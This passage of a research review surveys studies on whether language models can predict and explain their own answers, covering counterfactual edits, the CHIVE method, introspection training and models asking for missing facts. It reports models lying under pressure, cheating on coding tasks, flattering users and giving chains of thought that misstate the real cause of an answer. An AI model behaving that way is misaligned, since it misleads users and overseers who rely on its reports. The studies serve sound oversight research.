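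The studies also measure small edits differently. Kalyvas and colleagues scored closeness as the share of the text that survives the edit, and they note that a close edit need not be the smallest possible. Qwen 72B's edits to film reviews scored 0.78, so they changed about a fifth of the text. Changing "dull" to "engaging" moves a review well past neutral. Like the largest house, such an edit flips the answer by a wide margin and doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

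Turning a negative review into a positive one also doesn't require self-knowledge, since almost any reader would classify the edited review in the same way. The prompts in this study even refer to what "the classifier" would predict, not what "you" would answer. The model could succeed by using general knowledge of film reviews, which larger models have more of. On the house data, general knowledge is enough to work out the direction of the edit, but not the point at which a particular model's answer changes. Both studies can therefore be right. Larger models reliably write edits that flip their answers when a large edit is acceptable, but models of similar size struggle to identify the smallest edit that would change their answers.

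Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the words behind its classification and then change only those. They conclude that these *rationale-guided* explanations look better but are less faithful. The table gives some of their results for film reviews, with the plain request before the arrow and the rationale-guided one after it. The last column is the share of edits that fall on passages human readers had marked as evidence.

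| Model | Edits that flip the answer | Closeness to the original | Edits on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65% → 81% | 0.73 → 0.77 | 33% → 41% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% → 82% | 0.74 → 0.90 | 43% → 60% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% → 83% | 0.78 → 0.89 | 54% → 60% |
| Llama 70B | 82% → 89% | 0.88 → 0.92 | 44% → 58% |

For the two larger Qwen models, rationale-guided edits were smaller and better targeted by human standards than plain ones, but more of them failed. Mayne and colleagues found the same trade-off in tables of numbers. The pattern didn't hold across the whole study. Over both tasks, rationale-guided edits flipped the answer more often than plain ones in 11 of 20 comparisons, and their average was slightly higher (63% against 62%). They fell behind mainly for Qwen models of 14 billion parameters and more. A user therefore can't infer that a neat, well-targeted edit would work, and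 with some large models it is less likely to work than a cruder one.

### Models that reject their own edits

Errors are easier to see in arithmetic problems, because the correct answer and the model's answer are both single numbers. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B a problem about a box of sweets that starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles in weight. The model correctly answered 16. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, and it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when they gave it the problem in a new conversation.

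The model only had to change one number, the starting weight of the box. If the box starts at x pounds, it ends at 2(3x + 2), which is 25 when x is 3.5. The model changed the right number but gave it the wrong value, and then solved its own new problem incorrectly.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. For six of the seven models, 84% to 99% of edits to film reviews were valid. On mathematics, the rate was between 0% and 13%, partly because the prompt asked for the final number with no working. Their published results allow a smaller and a larger model to be compared in each of three families on the six datasets. The larger model did better in 12 of these 18 comparisons, although they write that smaller models did better. This agrees with the effect of size that Kalyvas and colleagues found.

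The researchers also had each model answer its revised problem in the original conversation. Mistral Small 24B never reached the target number in a new conversation but reached it 86% of the time in the original one. Gemma 2 27B went from 6% to 85%. The original conversation contains the request for a particular answer, so a model can simply repeat the number. On film reviews, however, the DeepSeek-R1 model reached its target 92% of the time in a new conversation and only 54% in the original one. As in Schwitzgebel's test with the octopuses, a user who asks a model to confirm its own edit in the same chat learns little about what it would answer elsewhere.

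Newer models still often fail to write edits that change their own answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), six models, including GPT-4o mini, MiniMax M2.5 and the medical model MedGemma 27B, each tried to rewrite 150 medical licensing exam questions so that a particular wrong option would become right. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25%) succeeded, and the most common failure was that the answer stayed the same. In one case, GPT-4o mini changed only the sex of a patient with an inflamed bowel and then gave the same answer.

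MedGemma did best, with 63% of its edits valid. In one question about a dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, it doubled the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, and its answer doubled from 1,500 to 3,000 units, as intended. The effect of this edit is easy to work out because the dose is calculated from the patient's weight. Other questions may have no small edit that leads to the target, because the researchers chose the first option that differed from the model's answer. They also counted an edit as valid only if a language model (usually GPT-4o mini) judged it plausible and limited in scope, and no clinician checked these judgments.

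When the rule behind a decision is written down, current models are good at naming what would have to change. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) gave 20 models the rules for decisions such as who qualifies for public housing, along with a refused application, and asked them to explain the refusal. One family had too much in savings and other assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed its explanation would reduce them, reapply and be refused again.

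Arunkumar counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the refusal. When several rules applied, the explanations from five recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92% to 99% of the time. This is an upper bound on how often the advice would work, since the explanation need not say how to change those facts. Still, it suggests that the earlier failures don't come from a general weakness in reasoning about what would happen if the facts were different. The models could read the rules in this test, but no text records the price at which o3 starts to call a house expensive. Mayne and colleagues also tested much older models, so current ones may predict their own boundaries better than the house-price results suggest.

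### What one more input would change

A model can also predict its answer to a fuller version of the question without writing that version itself. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested this with ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Two were commercial (GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5), and eight were open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Each model received only one of two inputs. For example, it got a film's plot summary without the poster and had to name the film's genres. In the same reply, it stated the genres it would name if it also had the poster. The researchers then supplied both inputs in a separate run.

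The table compares how often the models predicted a different answer with how often they gave one. Each figure is the median over 20 combinations of a model and a missing input.

| Task | The two inputs | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres of a film | Plot summary, poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even, odd or neither | Formula, graph | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Greatest possible flow through a network | Table of capacities, drawing | 0.0% | 34.4% |
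| Questions about a driving scene | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the answer changed more often than the model had predicted, and in the other two it never changed.

The mathematical tasks separate a model's knowledge of the problem from its knowledge of itself. A formula and its graph contain the same information, so adding the missing one can't change the correct answer. A model that predicts no change is therefore right about the problem, but it is wrong about its own behaviour if its answer does change. The models read drawings much less accurately than text, and a model that had misread a drawing of a network often changed its answer once it also had the table.

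The figure of 70.1% for films should be read with more caution. The researchers counted any difference between two lists of genres as a change, even one added genre. For the open models, switching between a prompt that asked for the self-report and one that asked only for the answer changed the list for about 60% of inputs, with no new information. Javadov and colleagues therefore ran further checks on the open models. When they used the same plain prompt to get the answers with one input and with both, 60.6% changed, though the models had predicted 8.8%. When they counted two lists as the same if at least half of the combined genres appeared in both, 22.1% changed, compared with a predicted 0.4%. The models underestimated the change under every measure, but its size depends heavily on what counts as a different answer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the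 new information from the model's sensitivity to any change in its input.

The predictions also depended on how the request was worded. The standard prompt told the model to repeat its answer if the missing input wouldn't change it, and described this as the expected answer when that input would add nothing. The researchers suspected that this sentence discouraged the models from predicting changes, so they tried four other wordings on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. On films, deleting the sentence raised the median predicted change from 10.3% to 32.0%. A more neutral version of the whole request gave 20.9%, and one that called both outcomes equally expected gave 17.6%. The actual change was 68.8%. Across all four tasks, the actual change exceeded the prediction in 52 of 64 comparisons with the new wordings and fell below it in four.

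Reasoning before answering didn't close the gap between predicted and actual change either. Javadov and colleagues could fairly compare results with and without reasoning only for the two smallest Gemma 4 models, because other open models often ran out of space before answering. With reasoning, these two predicted more change on films (10.4% against 2.3%), but their answers also changed more often (78.4% against 68.2%).

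Each model also had to say whether its input was sufficient to settle the answer. For films, the models called the input insufficient in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer later changed. When they called it insufficient, the answer changed 77.6% of the time, not much more than the 70.1% for all films. These judgments were more informative for driving scenes. There, the models called the input insufficient in 58.6% of the cases where the answer later changed, and the typical model was right every time it did so, although that test had only 55 questions.

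## Explaining unexpected answers in real conversations

In the tests so far, the experimenters decided in advance which facts could change. In a real conversation, nobody knows which of several hundred words in the prompt caused an odd answer. Researchers have mostly avoided this difficulty by adding a hint to a question, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favours option B. They sample the model with and without the hint, then ask it whether the hint changed its answer. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models on questions of this kind. But a model that has learned to look out for professors' opinions may still be unable to say why it misread a piece of code.

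In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues describe CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a set of AI agents that look for the cause of an unexpected answer when nobody has planted one. In one case, a comedy turned into a tale of psychological decline, and CHIVE traced the change to the user's phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigating agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

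### How CHIVE finds a cause

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times at a temperature of 1. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that decides whether a response shows the behaviour.
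3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses, and another model applies the yes/no question to every one.
4. **Verify.** A judge model reads the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation. The researchers keep only high-scoring investigations.

One investigation concerned a conversation in which a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that this call returns 2 to 9. It usually traced the arithmetic correctly, then summarised the range as running from `min` to `max`. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

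The investigator tried the following edits. The last column shows whether each edit changed the behaviour, according to the researchers' rule explained in the next part.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses that misstate the range | Did the edit change the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% | Yes |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% | Yes |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% | Yes |
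| Rename them to `range` and `offset` | 20% | Yes |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% | Unclassified |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% | Unclassified |
| Add a comment stating what each number does | 73% | No |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | No |

Only one response in 30 was wrong with the names `a` and `b`. The error depends on a pair of names that suggest limits, and a comment describing the arithmetic barely reduced it. With those names, a user who pressed "regenerate" would nearly always have seen the same mistake.

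### Which edits count as changing the behaviour

The researchers turn experiments like these into claims that a model can judge. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop the rest. Asking Gemma for bugs lowered the error rate by about 44 points, so that experiment is excluded.

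The gap means that chance rarely causes a wrong label. If an edit leaves a behaviour's real rate at 50%, two batches of 30 responses, one from before the edit and one from after, will often differ by 10 percentage points or more, but almost never by 50. The false claims are also plausible, because each describes an edit that the investigator thought worth testing.

The researchers then removed claims about behaviour with no clear cause, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording of the prompt. They don't expect anyone to predict such changes from a description of the model. They also removed claims whose edits changed several things at once, and claims that failed when another agent carried out the described edit in its own way. For Gemma, applying these filters and balancing true and false claims left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

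This selection limits what the results can show. Much of the variation that Faghih and colleagues measured by rewording questions may be of the Sarah-and-Anna kind, and a model could do well on CHIVE's claims without being able to predict any of that variation. The behaviours are also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, according to the summary of *Would this change your answer?* on Anthropic's blog.

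### Asking the model about its own transcript

The researchers tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They showed each model a conversation in which it had behaved unexpectedly, added a claim about its behaviour as the user's next message, and asked for a yes or no. They then trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 of these claims and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000. Claude Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B's behaviour, so Qwen3-8B might have learned only to imitate Opus's judgement. To rule this out for Qwen3.5-397B, the researchers had it investigate itself.

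They first tested the models on planted hints, which the training data had not targeted. Some hints were a user's opinion on a post from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Others suggested an answer to a multiple-choice exam question. The model had agreed with the hint in every case, and it had to say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. It would have done so in half the cases, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table gives the share of correct replies, calculated from the published rates of true and false alarms. The last column is for Claude Opus 4.8, which answered the same question after reading the same transcript.

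| Model | Type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The column for untrained models shows that a user learns almost nothing by simply asking a model whether a hint or opinion changed its answer. In at least 99% of cases, Qwen3-8B replied that removing the hint would change its answer, whether or not this was true. Qwen3.5-397B made the opposite mistake. It never reported that a user's opinion had changed its verdict, and it identified only 19% of the cases in which a hint had changed its exam answer.

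Training helped both models, but unevenly. Qwen3-8B still attributed its answer to the exam hint in 53% of the cases where the hint had made no difference. Qwen3.5-397B still rarely said yes, and identified only 11% of the verdicts that a user's opinion had changed. It learned more than its yes/no replies show. The probabilities behind those replies, which a user who reads only "No" doesn't see, better separated the verdicts the opinion had changed from those it hadn't.

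The researchers also tested the models on investigations they had kept out of training. Some came from WildChat and others from PETRI, a source not used in training, in which one AI steers another through scenarios designed to reveal bad behaviour. Scores are AUROCs, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Both trained models improved substantially on both sources and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on each. On the unfiltered WildChat claims they did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 for the smaller model and 0.033 for the larger. This advantage came mostly from the behaviours with vague causes that the filters had removed, so training may teach a model something about those of its habits that are harder to explain.

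### What an outside reader can predict

Opus 4.8 has no access to the inner workings of either Qwen model, so the Qwen models' matching it is not evidence that they have privileged access to themselves. Exchanging training data between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed no sign of privileged access.

The researchers also let Opus 4.8 use three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features while it judged claims about Gemma. Its AUROC was 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no gain either. The output of the most readable tool nearly always described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit had worked. Piskorz and colleagues could read the spread of a numerical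 forecast from activations using probes trained for that purpose, but nobody had trained these tools to link a feature of the prompt to its effect.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a follow-up from November 2026, reports that a model has an advantage over other models in judging its own behavior. It adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B, a separate role that shares the model's weights and answers questions about what the ordinary assistant did or would do. The later stage of the observer's training uses data made with CHIVE's method. The researchers tested the observer on whether the assistant had changed its view to please a user, lied under pressure or cheated on a coding task, among other things. The observer reached an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen reached 0.684 and 0.647.

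That gap probably exaggerates the value of sharing weights. The two trained outsiders were weak baselines, since an untrained outside model that only read the transcripts scored 0.828. The observer still scored 0.08 higher than that model, but only the observer had been trained on Qwen's behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from access to Qwen's internal state.

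The result for ordinary follow-up questions matters more to users. When the researchers put the same questions to the assistant in the usual way, it scored 0.776 before the observer training and 0.892 afterwards, although they had trained only the observer. Unlike with the planted hints above, asking revealed some information even without training. However, these scores come from the probabilities of the possible replies, and users see only the reply. When the observer had to reason and then state a probability, it scored 0.719, and further training that rewarded accurate predictions raised this to 0.823.

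### Explanations in the model's own words

A user who gets a strange answer is more likely to ask "Why did you say that?" than to propose a specific edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the two Qwen models, with mixed results, to write out the causes CHIVE's investigations had found and the experiments that supported them.

In tests with planted hints, Qwen3.5-397B attributed the answer to the hint in the right cases 59% of the time before training and 68% afterwards, compared with 64% for Opus 4.8. Qwen3-8B did not improve. It almost never mentioned the hint before training, and afterwards it attributed the answer to the hint in most cases. On moral questions, it did so 84% of the time when the hint had mattered and 82% when it hadn't, so it had learned to give this kind of explanation but not to tell when it was true.

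The researchers then measured *counterfactual simulatability*, or whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to changed prompts. Most studies have measured it on yes/no questions, but Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues extended it to news summaries and medical suggestions in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Karvonen and colleagues gave five other models a transcript and asked them to judge CHIVE's claims, with and without the Qwen model's explanation. Explanations from the untrained models helped none of the five. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but worsened the predictions of the strongest, which could already predict well from the transcript. The trained models proposed specific experiments very confidently, but the results they described were often wrong.

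A chain of thought can mislead in a similar way. When CHIVE studied Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, one prompt asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show came first in the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who believed the stated reason would have expected the order to make no difference.

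### Training the reasoning to be predictive

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to correct such reasoning directly. Their method gives a second model the question, the chain of thought and the answer, and asks it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. The method rewards the chain of thought if the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, for example to state that it followed a hint, and trains on a version that leads to the right prediction.

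Hase and Potts scored the predictions about planted hints by √(recall × specificity). Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the second model identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as not hint-driven. A predictor that never predicts a hint's influence scores 0, even if hints rarely affect answers. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, raised this score by about 35 points on exam questions. On a test of logical reasoning, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%.

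Prompting raised Qwen3-235B's score by at most 11 points, compared with 36 for training. The most effective prompt described the test itself, and asking for an exhaustive account of the model's reasoning worked less well. Giving gpt-oss-120b a larger reasoning budget made almost no difference. So a model can report the influence of a hint somewhat better when the prompt specifies what kind of influence to report, but a general request for honesty or detail helps less.

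Hase and Potts then replaced the hints with ordinary changes to the question. Another model wrote related questions, for instance by swapping "most" for "least" or one kind of mixture for another. The researchers kept those on which the first model and the predictor gave different answers, so that the predictor would need the reasoning. After training, prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, the rise came from answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning. On MMLU, the general exam where the hint training had worked well, there was no gain. The 2 points are plain accuracy and the 35 are not, so their ratio means little, but the contrast is still large, and training on hints did not carry over to ordinary changes.

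Hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, were also hard. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

Another of their experiments may explain the weak results on ordinary questions. They put the hint in the changed question, so the model had to explain in advance how it would react to a hint it hadn't seen. The model guessed which hint to discuss, and when it guessed wrong, its reasoning didn't help the predictor. A written explanation covers only a few of the many things that could change in a question. A user with a particular change in mind will probably learn more by asking about that change than by asking for a general explanation, which fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that specific claims gave better results.

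### Whether explanations help people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model, helped people predict its answers to yes/no puzzles, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each of 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They made predictions first without an explanation from GPT-4, then with one.

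The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which chance could easily produce.

The type of change mattered more than the explanation. When the new question only swapped a word such as "all" for "some", people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 82% of the time without an explanation, often by assuming that it would repeat its answer. When the new question reversed a premise, they were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than tossing a coin. GPT-4's explanations often didn't mention the condition that had changed.

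Language models used as judges in place of human readers appeared to gain far more from the explanations. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But these judges could decline to guess, and without an explanation the weaker one scored as low as 40.5% on yes/no questions. That is below chance, which suggests that declining counted as an error. Part of the gain may therefore come from the judges guessing more often. On questions that people also answered, the judge model made the same prediction as the human only about 60% of the time, so its gains are poor evidence that people would benefit.

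Some explanations led volunteers to change correct predictions to wrong ones. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would also call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth classify this as a case where a plausible detail in the explanation did not determine the model's next answer.

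## Naming what is missing and asking for it, as an interviewer would

An interviewer treats an answer as provisional and asks what would change it, whereas a model explaining its answer defends what it has already said. A user can instead ask the model to say why its answer might vary, name the facts it lacks and ask for the one that matters most.

### Why a model's answers disagree

The right remedy for uncertainty depends on its cause, and *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates three causes. An ambiguous question calls for a clarifying question, a gap in the model's knowledge calls for looking something up, and randomness in the choice of tokens calls for a different sampling setting.

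Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, tried to tell whether a model was uncertain because the question was ambiguous or because it lacked knowledge, by having a second model read its answers. They put each question to Llama 3 8B or GPT-3.5 Turbo ten times and kept the questions whose answers varied a lot. OpenAI's o1-mini then read the ten answers to each question and chose one of three labels: ambiguous question, missing knowledge, or both. The prompt attributed the answers to a fictional character called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

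One question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers were Robert Borden, until July, and others were Arthur Meighen, from July. They differ only in how they interpret "in 1920", so the question is ambiguous. Another question was the order of energy changes in a battery-powered torch. Five of the ten answers started with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. That question is clear, and the answers starting with electrical energy leave out the chemical energy stored in the battery.

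Nan and colleagues give no accuracy for the labels because they had no reliable labels to compare them with. Instead, they had each question rewritten more clearly and sampled the model again. If ambiguity had caused the answers to disagree, the rewrite should reduce the disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. The table shows how far entropy fell.

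| Questions | Model | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (2,002 factual questions, many ambiguous) | Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA (500 school science questions) | Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is as expected in every row, but the rewrite also helped a lot where o1-mini had blamed missing knowledge. Some of the fall in disagreement is probably chance, since questions picked because ten answers disagreed tend to show less disagreement in the next ten. So the labels contain some information about the cause, but a user shouldn't put much weight on any one of them. When Llama 3 8B labelled its own answers, the order was the same on AmbigQA but the gaps were smaller (28%, 23% and 21%). Any outside reader could do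 this labelling, as with summaries of a model's samples.

When the model answering a question lacked knowledge, o1-mini also had to name the missing fact. The researchers searched the web for a passage explaining it, put that passage before the question and sampled answers again. They used physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. On the questions it had been unsure about, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry. Llama 3 8B gained only five or six points.

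The samples look small. The gain for o1-mini in chemistry, from 52.2% to 56.5%, fits a change from 12 to 13 right answers out of 23. The researchers compared the passage with no passage, so it is unclear whether naming the exact fact helped more than any text on the topic would have. They also checked 40 questions by hand and found that the models still got 23 wrong with the passage, usually through errors in logic or calculation.

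### Mistaking a missing fact for a missing ability

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked models why they couldn't do a task. Each of five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, wrote tasks it considered possible for itself and tasks it considered impossible for a stated reason. Each model then received 800 of its own tasks and could either answer or decline and give a reason. Even the most consistent model agreed with its earlier verdict only 80% of the time.

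Most of the models had trouble recognising missing context. When given tasks it had itself written to have missing or incoherent context, GPT-4o identified that as the problem in only 36% of them. Mistral Large did so in 17%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 83%. Kale and Nadadur suggest that models fill the gap from their training data and answer anyway. When GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Mistral Large declined a task for a reason other than the original one, the most common error was to cite a limit of their own ability when the problem was the context. This error made up 31% to 53% of the mismatched reasons.

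Part of this confusion comes from the labels. The category for limits of ability includes tasks that are "illogical or ill-formed", and all three models most often confused that category with "incoherent context". A person might struggle to tell those apart too. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found the opposite bias, in which models tended to call the question ambiguous and seldom reported that they lacked the capacity to answer it. A model's diagnosis evidently depends on the reasons it can choose from.

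### Picking the one question that makes a problem solvable

To test whether a model knows what to ask, experimenters need problems for which one question is provably right. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) creates them by removing one fact from a solvable problem. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the goal is to find how many she has now. The model chooses from a list whether to ask how many eggs she had at first, ask how many she ate, or answer that no question is needed. Only the first question helps, because the number she ate is already given.

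Each problem consists of variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target. A variable is sufficient if learning its value, whatever it turns out to be, determines the target. The model has to find a sufficient variable among the options. In the logic problems, the rules describe an imaginary person (for example, if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn). In the planning problems, the model needs the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked at the start. The logic problems have 38 options on average, and the planning problems have 46.

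| Model | School maths in words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 27% | 24% |

These figures are the percentages of correct choices when the models were given a plain request. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised Claude's planning score to 34% but lowered GPT-4o's to 16%. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

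A model that could solve a problem could not always choose the right question to ask about it. GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of every logic problem but chose the right question for only 27% of them. Solving one version is a lenient test, because the answer is either true or false and a problem can have several completed versions, so a model that guessed would often pass.

Noticing that a fact is missing and knowing which fact it is were only weakly related skills, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.29 across the four sets of problems. On the planning problems, models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Given the choice to answer or reply "not sure", Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "not sure" for 4.6% of the problems, Gemini for 1.4% and GPT-4o for 0.7%, although 41.8% of the problems lacked a necessary fact.

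### When several facts are missing

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this test to problems that lack up to four facts, and to newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Suppose a player in a guessing game knows that an animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and asks whether it has gills. If it does, it is the shark. If it doesn't, the player must also ask whether it lays eggs, which rules the dolphin in or out, and whether it has feathers, which separates the penguin from the turtle. The problem therefore lacks three facts, even though one question might be enough.

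When asked how many facts were missing from an incomplete logic problem, the newer models nearly always recognized that something was missing, answering "none" only 0.6% of the time. But the question itself suggests that something may be missing, which a user's question normally doesn't. The models counted correctly less than half the time when two or more facts were missing, and with two missing they guessed too low over four times as often as too high.

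The models were worse at identifying which facts were missing. When two were missing, no model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time, and when three were missing, none exceeded 20%. Telling the models how many to look for helped only a little. They solved the problems correctly once they had all the missing values, so these were not failures of logic.

Models did better when they could ask one question at a time and see the reply. A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, exchanges that recovered on the second question gathered enough information at a rate within five percentage points of those that started well. Models recovered more often when more of the facts in their reasoning before the first question were ones the problem required, but recognising that information was missing made almost no difference. This is only a correlation,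 but it suggests that a prompt should request specific missing facts rather than a general admission of uncertainty.

A model can ask the right questions and still give the wrong answer. In the Twenty Questions part of the study, Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave several models the same finished exchange of questions and replies, and some identified the target much more reliably than others.

### Answering without asking

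These tests all invite the model to ask a question. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a model has to decide for itself whether to ask. It turns medical exam questions into conversations in which the model starts with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a second program plays the patient and replies with facts from the record. Without an explicit option to ask, the models always answered at once. Given the option, they still asked nothing in most cases. The table shows how GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, did on the larger set of questions.

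| What the model received or could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No patient information | 36.7% |
| Basic facts, answering at once | 45.6% |
| Basic facts, with the option to ask | 42.2% |
| Basic facts, asking unless confident | 50.2% |
| The full record | 55.8% |

Simply letting the model ask questions made its answers worse. It often repeated questions or asked about things that weren't in the record, and it was poor at using information presented as a dialogue. When the researchers deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, accuracy was 2.3 points higher than when the model answered immediately without asking questions, so the questions had brought in something useful.

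In the most successful version, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale, gave its reasons and asked a question if the rating was too low. Writing out the reasons led to better questions. In one case, the model noted that the patient had said nothing about liver disease, then asked about yellow skin and dark urine.

More recent models also tend to answer before asking for missing information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on health questions from HealthBench, a collection of conversations that physicians helped to design. When physicians had judged that more context was needed but there was no sign of danger, GPT-5.4 gave inappropriately specific guidance 73% of the time and DeepSeek R1 96% of the time. When the question contained signs of an emergency, the rates for the five models were 5%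 to 36%.

Handler and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to abstain when uncertain, ask when context was missing, escalate when a case might be urgent and refuse unsafe requests. The prompt lowered the failure rate across all 861 questions by only four to eight percentage points, for example from 21% to 16% for GPT-5.4. It did not increase needless clarification requests or escalations, which occurred on about 3.5% of the questions that already had enough context, with or without the prompt. Language models judged the responses, though separate judges agreed well.

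Models also differ widely in how often they ask for missing information during longer tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave each of three models 100 underspecified office tasks and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked a question 43% of the way through its actions and Claude halfway through, when they had already done much of the work that a reply might have changed.

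A longer chain of thought may make a model commit to an answer sooner. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,050 medical cases one observation at a time. After each observation, the model could wait for more or submit a final diagnosis. Three other models had marked the point where the evidence first ruled out every alternative, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash submitted before that point in 25% of cases and Qwen3.8-27B in 37%. With extended reasoning, they did so in 97% and 94% of cases, and Qwen's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%.

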